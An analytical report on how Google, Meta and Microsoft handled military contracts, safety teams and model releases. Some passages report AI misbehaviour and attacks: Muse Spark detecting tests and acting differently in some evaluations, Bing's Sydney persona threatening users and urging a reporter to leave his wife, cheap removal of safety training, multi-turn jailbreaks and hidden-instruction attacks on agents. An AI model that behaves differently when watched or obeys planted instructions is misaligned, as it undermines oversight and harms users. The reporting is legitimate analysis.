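On the day Google signed the contract, more than 580 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice-presidents. They argued that only a complete refusal could guarantee that Google's AI was not used to cause harm, because the company would neither know about misuse on classified systems nor be able to stop it. Google confirmed the deal the next day, according to The Next Web.

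The letter gathered about 1,000 signatures, by the anonymous researcher's count, but Google changed nothing in response. Management had not told staff about signing the contract. Employees shared news stories in group chats, Transformer reported, and the closest thing to an announcement was a note in a routine newsletter, in which Walker supported lawful use of AI without mentioning a contract.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said staff had lost influence since 2018 because layoffs had weakened their position and Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network on which they used to organise. Employees also had reason to fear for their jobs, since in 2024 Google had fired more than two dozen people who protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel.

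The difference in stakes probably mattered more. Maven was worth a few million dollars, and Google could drop it without provoking a fight with the government. By April 2026, every supplier could see from Anthropic's treatment what might happen if it refused, and a letter that arrived on the day of signing could hardly outweigh that risk.

### Turner's attempt to win over senior staff

Turner doubted that even 100 resignations would move Google, so he tried to persuade a few people it could not easily replace. He later published a long account of his campaign. It gives only his side, and much of it concerns private messages and meetings.

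Turner put most of his hope in Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge. In late February he organised a private petition asking Dean to oppose a Pentagon deal, and he says about 250 colleagues signed. In March he persuaded Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that Google researchers' signatures on the brief had made some officials more worried that Google might back out of military work again. If so, Turner's campaign had an effect, but Google signed the deal seven weeks after the brief.

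Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with binding contract language and a seven-member review body under the chief scientist, with two seats for Google Cloud. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days. Management could overrule it, but would have to disclose doing so to the company's AI staff in a yearly report. Turner says he suggested over lunch that Dean lead the body, and that Dean did not take up the idea.

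On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner never received an evaluation. He says senior managers meanwhile kept assuring him that Google would not accept such terms. An unnamed DeepMind researcher, who may have been Turner, told Transformer the same.

Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave. But Pichai may have heard such a threat and decided that losing Dean would hurt less than angering the Pentagon. Dean left in August, and Turner credited him with honouring his pledge. No public evidence connects Dean's departure with the contract, and Google invested in his new company.

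Turner resigned over the deal, as did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who told colleagues that management had "lost its moral compass", according to TechRadar's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was one of the tensions inside the lab before its leadership changed that August.

Hassabis's role is the hardest to judge. According to Turner, he had almost four weeks to press for some version of the proposal, and the final contract contained nothing like it. He may have agreed with the deal, since he helped drop the 2018 pledge, or he may have objected in private and lost.

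### The London union drive

Some of DeepMind's British staff began trying to unionise in February 2025, after Google dropped its pledge. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at the lab who voted backed a request for recognition, Computer Weekly reported. Recognition would require Google to negotiate with the CWU and a second union, Unite, on behalf of about 1,000 people. Google pointed out that the wider staff had not voted, according to Fortune (2026). The company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

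After the talks failed, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that Google had left the matter to personnel staff as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarised a Wired report. By the start of December the organisers expected a vote soon but had no date. The union would represent 1,200 staff, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

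The organisers want Google to end its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries and to let employees refuse work on ethical grounds. Google says it would have to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday. British law supports this position, because compulsory recognition covers only those subjects unless both sides agree to add others. A union could still win employees the right to refuse particular work, which Google could grant without cancelling a contract, but it would be much less likely to force Google to give up its Pentagon contract.

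The campaign may already have helped to win one concession. Sofia Liguori, a researcher involved in the union drive, resigned over the military contracts and published her employment terms, which banned her from criticising DeepMind for life. Steinhorn says the company is now considering changing those clauses, including in existing contracts. That would let former staff criticise Google's military work more freely.

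### How other companies answered the Pentagon

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks with Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the start-up Reflection (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). By then SpaceX owned xAI, which had made its own deal in February. Anthropic was the only major AI lab without an agreement. It had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

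OpenAI, which also has no parent company, announced its own deal within hours, so the lack of a parent company cannot explain why Anthropic refused. Companies that signed did not necessarily approve of the Pentagon's methods. Microsoft, for example, made an agreement after filing a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit.

OpenAI seems to have obtained better terms than Google. It said it kept full discretion over its safety mechanisms, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Bullock thought this gave some contractual protection that Google's agreement lacked, but warned that OpenAI had published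 only part of its contract, so unpublished clauses might undo that protection.

Public pressure may explain some of the difference. Lawfare reported that customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had been "rushed" and looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Google's agreement came two months later and attracted less attention. By then, Google could also argue that its competitors had accepted the Pentagon's basic terms.

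Ownership had more effect on who could refuse. Anthropic's leaders controlled both the model and the contract, so they could act on their objection and accept the consequences for their own company. Hassabis, Legg and Dean had all signed a pledge against autonomous weapons, but Pichai had to weigh any objection from them against the risk to the rest of Alphabet's business. A parent company with many government customers may well be less likely to refuse, but only one major lab has refused, so the evidence is weak.

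## Meta from open research lab to closed product model

Meta, like Google, kept its main AI research lab separate from its products for years, then put researchers, product teams and infrastructure under one manager. Meta's change was sharper. Its old lab published almost everything, including the weights of a large language model, but in April 2026 its new lab released a model that outsiders could not download and most developers could not use. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded the company and controls about 61% of its shareholder votes, personally announced most of the large steps in between.

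### FAIR and the uses of openness

Facebook, as Meta was called until 2021, set up Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in December 2013. Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of the neural networks that recognise images, to run it. LeCun kept his university post and ran the lab rather like a university department. Its researchers pursued the long-term goal of understanding intelligence, chose many of their own problems, and published their papers and code.

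This openness helped FAIR recruit, because joining a company that keeps its work secret can damage a scientist's career. FAIR offered a company's pay and computers without that drawback. In early 2017 it released PyTorch, a set of programming tools for building neural networks, which universities and other companies adopted widely. Meta benefited because outsiders found PyTorch's faults and extended it for free, and new recruits already knew how to use it.

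Meta could afford to give research away because it made its money from advertising. In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. Both reasons made commercial sense, but the first would no longer apply once Meta had a model it wanted to sell.

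FAIR announced its first Llama language model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. The weights leaked within about a week. In July Meta released Llama 2 for most commercial uses, though any company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Llama therefore had open weights but was never open source in the strict sense, which allows no such restriction.

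### The product group and the end of the Responsible AI team

Three days after announcing the first Llama, Zuckerberg created a separate product group for generative AI. Ahmad Al-Dahle led it and reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. The group took over Llama from the second version on, so FAIR lost the project that soon mattered most to the company. By May 2025, only three of the original Llama paper's 14 authors still worked at Meta, according to Business Insider's count. Two of those who left had helped found the French lab Mistral.

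Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. The team had looked for problems such as bias in the company's models. Most of its members moved to the generative AI product group and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta said the change would bring these staff closer to its products, and that it would keep investing in safe and responsible development.

Google made much the same argument five months later, when it moved its responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind. At both companies, the staff lost some independence from the people who had to ship the models. The loss may have been small at Meta. Business Insider had reported that layoffs had already left little of the team and that it had never had much autonomy.

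### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had published a cheap and very capable open model in January, and Meta had scheduled its first conference for Llama developers for the end of April. The day before the release, The Information reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice because it did badly on reasoning and mathematics. When asked why Meta released the model on a Saturday, Zuckerberg said that was when it was ready.

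In its launch announcement, Meta said that one of the new models, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Meta noted in small print that it had entered an "experimental chat version". That version, which Meta did not release, wrote the kind of long, cheerful answers that voters tend to like. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

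*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues published later that month, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the study. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates a ranking even if nobody tunes the variants for the voters. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

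Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. It denied the more serious charge of training the model on the test questions. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," an executive wrote at the time, as quoted by Weiss (2026) in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*.

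In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was so upset that he lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun also said that the group, under pressure to move quickly, had chosen safe and proven methods over FAIR's newer ideas. His account of the benchmarks matches what Meta had admitted, but his explanation of why Llama 4 was weak deserves some caution because he did not run the group and was by then promoting a different approach to AI through his own company.

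Meta published a paper of about 90 pages on Llama 3 but only a model card for Llama 4. The card had one paragraph each on weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, and no scores that would let a reader check its conclusions about safety. This omission mattered more than the one in Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google could still have fixed or withdrawn its closed model.

Meta also announced Behemoth, a much larger model with nearly two trillion parameters, which was still in training. The company postponed and later abandoned it, according to Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta face first tough test after layoffs*. Zuckerberg has since conceded that Llama 4 was "off the trajectory that we needed to be on". He had wrongly assumed that making language models larger would work much like Meta's other machine learning, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs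 holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. This makes the failure partly his own, because he judged a research problem by his experience of systems that rank posts and advertisements.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Shortly after the Llama 4 launch, Zuckerberg called Alexandr Wang, co-founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. They talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. He recommended having a small team of exceptional people and being willing to start again from scratch, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026).

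In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, but much of what Meta wanted was its chief executive, Wang, who became Meta's first chief AI officer. In a memo to staff on 30 June, Zuckerberg announced a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which would include the teams working on foundation models and products, FAIR, and a new lab to build the next generation of models. Wang would lead it with Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub. The memo also named 11 researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goldman (2025) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*.

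Wang is an entrepreneur without a research career. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, now worked under him. At Google, by contrast, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had both risen through the research lab they came to lead. Zuckerberg evidently thought Meta needed someone who could recruit quickly and rebuild the organisation more than it needed another scientist in charge.

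In August Wang divided the organisation into four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure, whose leaders all reported to him. The training group was the new TBD Lab, short for "to be determined". In an email that Business Insider published and Meta did not confirm, he told staff that the structure would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term". Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, saw the change as a way to keep people on Meta's apps for longer, which was mainly what investors wanted from AI. Meta still earned nearly all its revenue from advertising.

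On 22 October Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but spared TBD Lab. Wang said a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. CNBC reported that just under 3,000 people remained, so the cuts removed about one job in six. That month The Information reported that FAIR's researchers had to go through an extra review before publishing, a change that had angered LeCun.

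LeCun announced in November that he would leave at the end of the year to found a company. He had long argued that language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, and wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. He would probably have found it hard to stay under any leadership, because Meta had put nearly all its money behind the approach he rejected. But the company had tolerated that disagreement for years while FAIR was separate and research prestige helped Meta recruit. Once it could attract researchers with pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, it needed LeCun's reputation much less.

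Wang's control was not complete. In March 2026 Meta created an applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, who reported to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. The group's task, described in an internal memo as a "data engine", was to help Meta's models improve faster. Kahn reported that many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang. Another possible explanation is a division of labour, since new models need many examples of people carrying out tasks and a research lab is a poor place to produce them. According to Weiss, some of the engineers Meta moved into the group found collecting this data mind-numbing.

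### Who gained compute and who lost it

TBD Lab gained the most. While recruiting for it in July 2025, Zuckerberg promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher" in the industry. A company can raise that figure by buying chips, employing fewer researchers, or moving chips from one team to another.

Suppose 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips equally, so each has 100. If the company buys no more chips but reserves 60,000 of them for a team of 100 people, each team member's share rises sixfold to 600. The share of each of the other 900 researchers falls by more than half, to about 44.

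Meta was also buying chips rapidly, so FAIR's share of them could fall without its total falling. But FAIR had been in decline since before Wang arrived. Former employees told Fortune in April 2025 that the lab was "dying a slow death" and received less computing power than the generative AI group. LeCun replied that FAIR was making a new beginning and returning to long-term research. Six months later, FAIR lost staff in a round of cuts that did not affect TBD Lab.

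In December 2025 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed people, that Cox and Bosworth had also asked Wang's team to help the product divisions by using Instagram and Facebook data to improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang had argued for catching up with OpenAI and Google first. The lab seems to have won much of this argument. It trained its strongest models of 2026 at Prometheus, a new data centre in Ohio that draws about a gigawatt of power, though Meta has not published how it divides its chips among research, feeds and advertising.

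### The closed release of Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new organisation, on 8 April 2026. It had delayed the model after it fell short of competitors in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This was a respectable result for a team that had rebuilt its software, data and model design in nine months.

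People could use Muse Spark in the Meta AI app and on its website. A few selected partners could try it through a programming interface (API), which lets developers build a model into their own software. Meta did not publish the model's weights. Kahn observed that Muse Spark was then more closed than the models Meta's competitors sold, although Meta hoped to open later versions.

Wang later gave a safety reason for the decision. He told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in its training, above all biological risk, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He said several other risks were also elevated and that other labs were finding the same as their models grew.

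Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* classed the model as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Muse Spark did far better than human experts on some of Meta's tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. Meta could not rule out that releasing the model without safeguards would substantially help someone carry out an attack. Meta's rules therefore allowed a release only with safeguards that reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

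Those safeguards came in three layers. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter people who keep trying, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. On one set of biological requests, the protected system refused 98%, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was less robust on prohibited content in general, where an automated attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% against Claude and 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

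Two of the three layers work only while Meta runs the model on its own computers. Meta can't monitor a user who downloads the weights, and that user can train the model to stop refusing requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters for less than $200. Wang's explanation is technically sound because an open release would have let users get around the safeguards that made Muse Spark acceptable inside Meta's app.

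But the report does not show how dangerous an open release would have been. Meta assumed that attackers would not have the weights and so did not test what they could do by retraining the model. It had little reason to run such tests if it had already ruled out an open release, but without them Wang's claim lacks direct evidence. The tests Meta did run gave less support to his remark about other risks, because Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" for cyberattacks and for loss of human control, and found it well behind its competitors at hacking.

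A comparison with open models also makes it harder to believe that biological risk alone kept Muse Spark closed. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the difficult steps between a would-be attacker and a working weapon. On biological threats, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and the best open model 56.3. The two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an attack, and Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats. Small differences in such scores mean little, and Meta could reasonably refuse to add a second dangerous model to the first. But judging by these tests, anyone could already download a model about as useful for biological attacks.

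### Who judged the risk

Meta wrote that the "key decision-makers" on whether Muse Spark crossed a risk threshold were the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. As chief AI officer, Wang therefore helped judge the risks of a model he also had to deliver. Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff took part and signed off the conclusions, but Meta does not explain what would have happened if they had disagreed with him. Meta was still more open about who decides than Google, which leaves the equivalent decision to an unnamed "governance function".

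The report was far better than the Llama 4 card. According to Meta's announcement, the company had just expanded its safety framework to cover loss of control and to require such reports. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from four companies and praised Meta for separating the danger of the model without safeguards from the danger of the product with them. Samadi added that this approach makes the safety case depend much more on the evidence for the safeguards. Meta withheld some details of the safeguards because publishing them would help attackers, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to check the protections on which the release depended.

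Apollo Research, an outside testing company, found that Muse Spark detected when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Meta investigated and found signs of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or affected the launch decision.

The document is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Meta had given some headline results on launch day, and it may also have published an earlier version of the document, since Samadi mentions a changelog.

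### The commercial explanation

Meta was considering a closed model before it had Muse Spark to test. In July 2025, around the start of the nine-month rebuild, the New York Times reported that senior members of the new lab had discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Meta replied that its position on open source had not changed and that it expected to keep training both open and closed models. Later that month, Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Safety was therefore part of Meta's public case from early on, but the concern was a general one about future systems and could not have come from tests of Muse Spark.

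The financial pressure was severe. Zuckerberg recalled discussing a cheque of "$100 billion or $200 billion" with Wang late in 2025. At an executive gathering in Hawaii around that time, Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to Witman. A company that spends this much needs either a large improvement in its advertising or something new to sell. The new lab prioritised models that Meta could keep to itself and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. Releasing the weights would have let other companies offer the same model at a lower price and let competitors study Meta's new design closely.

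Meta tried to start selling access to the model almost immediately. Two days after the launch, Wang told developers that the API was coming soon. Its release slipped from April to May and then to June, and the Miami Herald attributed the delay to software bugs and infrastructure problems. Neither Meta nor the story's unnamed sources mentioned holding it back for safety reasons. The API opened as a public preview on 9 July, with version 1.1 of the model.

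The delay shows that Meta wanted to earn money from outside developers in April and failed for ordinary engineering reasons. This does not refute Wang, since a company can monitor its API customers in ways that it cannot monitor people who hold the weights. But the commercial motive explains the early discussions of a closed model, which the test results cannot explain. Meta had probably settled on a closed product before the biological tests came back, and the tests then gave it a good reason not to reconsider.

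### Later Muse models and the return of open weights

Meta dated its evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1 the day of the model's release, an improvement on what it did in April. Meta (2026) reported that, before safeguards, it could no longer rule out "high risk" for cyberattacks as well as for chemical and biological weapons.

A month later Zuckerberg promised to open some of the company's models again. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he argued that the greatest danger lay in a few institutions controlling superintelligence, and that safety should rest on a balance of power. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, answered that Meta's path would end in "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to pause advanced development, according to Fortune (2026). Their disagreement depends on whether defenders with a powerful model can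 keep up with attackers who have the same one. Defenders may be able to keep up in software, which people can repair quickly. It is much less safe to assume this for biological weapons, because vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software updates.

Alongside the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single home computer. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Meta also promised to release an open version of the far larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

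Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board, instead of him, would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether the company had met them, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. This could let safety staff appeal to the board if Wang overruled their objections. But Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the members of Meta's board of directors. If that is the board he meant, it could restrain Wang more easily than it could restrain him.

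*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would open the weights. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but that the exemption does not cover frontier models. Opening its strongest models would therefore give Meta little legal relief.

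The company's main product that month was Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for users around the clock. Wang's staff built a prototype in a week or two in February, then spent seven months making it reliable and testing it against a list of more than 100 abilities. Fewer than 200 people worked on it, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), and more than 200 researchers report directly to Wang. This flat structure speeds up decisions, but it leaves Wang, who helps judge the risks of every model, very little time to hear an individual researcher's doubts.

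Muse opened in the United States on 8 September, and Zuckerberg said the following month that more than 10 million people had used it. Someone can trick an agent like Muse into acting against its user by hiding instructions in a web page or email, a danger that hardly applied to the April chatbot. In Meta's April tests, such attacks succeeded against Muse Spark 11.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 0.2% to 3% for the three leading competitors. Meta called this a baseline for future products, because the chatbot could not yet act through a user's other accounts.

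Five months later it was selling such a product, though with newer models and more safeguards. Muse keeps passwords away from the agent and starts with permission only to read email. Other agents watch for hidden instructions, and a person must approve logins and payments, according to The Next Web.

Muse Wonder, which Meta considers its first frontier model, followed on 12 October. Developers could use it through the API and Muse Code, Meta's programming tool. A stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, was available only to Muse Code subscribers, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

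Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, as it had promised in August. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers. Its licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's and lets "many developers" use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title compares the model only with other US open-weight models, so Chinese models may be stronger. These include the models of Alibaba, which faces its own choice between open and closed releases.

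The release makes Wang's explanation for April look less complete. He said Meta had kept the first Muse Spark closed because of biological and other risks, yet six months later Meta released the weights of a later model in the same family. Meta said it had given this model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds for release. It promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the weights before they could read the most detailed evidence that this was safe. The extra training may work well against ordinary misuse, but Meta's announcement did not address how much of it survives when a skilled user retrains the model.

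Meta opened Muse Spark only when it had something better to sell, though an open release might also have become safer by then. Meta had had six more months to develop its safeguards, and other companies' open models had improved, which reduces the harm that one more can add. By mid-October Meta had returned to open weights, but it was no longer giving away its best models as it had in the Llama years. Since August it has given away a small model and an older large one, and kept its best work behind its own apps, subscriptions and API.

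## Microsoft between OpenAI's models and its own

Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its products before it built a lab to train comparable ones, whereas Google and Meta built AI labs first and asked them for products later. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually put in $13 billion, according to *Microsoft's Satya Nadella bet big on OpenAI and Copilot* (Oreskovic, 2026). It was an investor, supplied the computing power and held a licence to the models, but it has never been OpenAI's parent company. OpenAI decided how to train and test a model, while Microsoft could decide when to release it to its own customers.

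### The launch of the Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft presented a version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, so the public first used OpenAI's strongest model in a Microsoft product, before OpenAI announced the model on 14 March. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Microsoft had less to lose than Google, because Bing had a small share of the search market and brought in little of Microsoft's revenue.

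Microsoft let people in gradually from a waiting list, which more than a million joined within two days. The chatbot made factual errors, including in Microsoft's launch demonstration, where it misstated figures from the clothing company Gap's financial results. In long conversations it also argued with users, insulted them and sometimes threatened them. Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a two-hour exchange in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

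Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. Ten days after the launch, it limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day, then began to relax the limits within a week. Microsoft could act quickly because it ran the model on its own computers.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such faults "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He had a point, since few professional testers spend two hours talking to a search engine about its feelings. But Microsoft had already tried the chatbot outside the lab. In November 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney was being rude. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing the model into Bing without more training, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, but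 it could not make Microsoft follow that advice.

### Tests in India and the joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4. He also said the board learned of the tests from reports of odd behaviour and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

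Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied it, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He later withdrew the denial and said Microsoft had run small tests that mixed Bing's results with those of an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later. The central claim is well established because Microsoft, which had the most reason to dispute it, confirmed it.

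According to a March 2025 Wall Street Journal account of Sam Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's directors learned of the missed review when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting, not from the company's managers.

The tests were small and no one has reported serious harm from them, but they show that the safety board depended on Microsoft's staff to tell it about tests. Microsoft already had the model on its servers, so it could start a test without asking OpenAI to unlock it. Both companies also wanted the product to succeed. Late approval could not protect people who had already used the chatbot.

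### The end of the Ethics and Society team

In March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers turn the company's AI principles into specific decisions. The team had about 30 members in 2020, according to Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who first reported the elimination in the newsletter Platformer. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of the members to other teams, leaving about seven.

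Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, explained the October cut to the people it affected. He said that pressure from Scott and Nadella was "very, very high" to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because the pressures would remain the same. He also said that the team was evolving and that more of its work would happen inside product groups. A recording is much better evidence than an unnamed employee's memory, but Montgomery was speaking about the October cut, and the final one came during a company-wide round of 10,000 layoffs.

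Microsoft disputed that it was giving up on the work. It told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. Natasha Crampton, who ran that office, wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The total grew to more than 400 in the second half of the year, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

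These figures make it hard to argue that Microsoft abandoned responsible AI. But nearly two thirds of the people Crampton counted also had another job, and a product manager who spends part of the week on risk still answers to someone who wants the product shipped. The Ethics and Society team's main task had been to raise awkward questions. It had warned, for instance, that Bing's image generator could harm artists by copying their styles, and suggested blocking the names of living artists from prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the tool in several countries without adopting the team's suggestions. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns.

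### WizardLM-2 and a test that came too late

A year later, Microsoft enforced a launch rule on one of its own research groups only after the group had released its models. On 15 April 2024, the WizardLM group published WizardLM-2, a family of three language models with open weights. The group had built them by further training existing models from Meta and Mistral. In the group's own tests, the largest came close to the best closed models of the time.

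The group removed the models within about a day. It apologised on X, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which Microsoft required before a release. Toxicity tests measure how readily a model produces abuse, slurs and similar material. The group said it had not published a model for months, did not know the new release process and would put the models back as soon as it finished the test.

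By then people had downloaded the weights and posted copies elsewhere. The withdrawal affected only Microsoft's own pages, and the copies stayed in use.

This was a fairly mild failure. Toxicity is a modest risk beside weapons or cyberattacks, the models the group started from were already public, and nobody has shown that WizardLM-2 was unusually abusive. Microsoft also deserves some credit for making the group comply with a rule that it could have quietly waived. But unlike a product team using Google's launch software, the WizardLM researchers could evidently upload their models without anyone checking whether they had finished the list. Open weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them, so the test needed to happen before release.

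### Suleyman's arrival and the agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI became obvious in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman with almost no warning to Microsoft, its largest investor. He returned five days later. During the crisis Nadella insisted that Microsoft had the rights and the people to continue alone if necessary, but Microsoft had no model of its own that could replace GPT-4.

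In March 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection AI. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI. He took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products, including its assistant, Copilot, and reported directly to Nadella, according to 新浪网's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026).

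Suleyman's division could not yet compete with OpenAI, partly because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI by itself. Suleyman told Fortune in November 2025 that the contract had also limited the size of the models Microsoft could train. He had an interest in blaming the contract for his lab's slow start, but the companies' announcement of new terms supports his account of the AGI restriction, since it presents Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI by itself as new.

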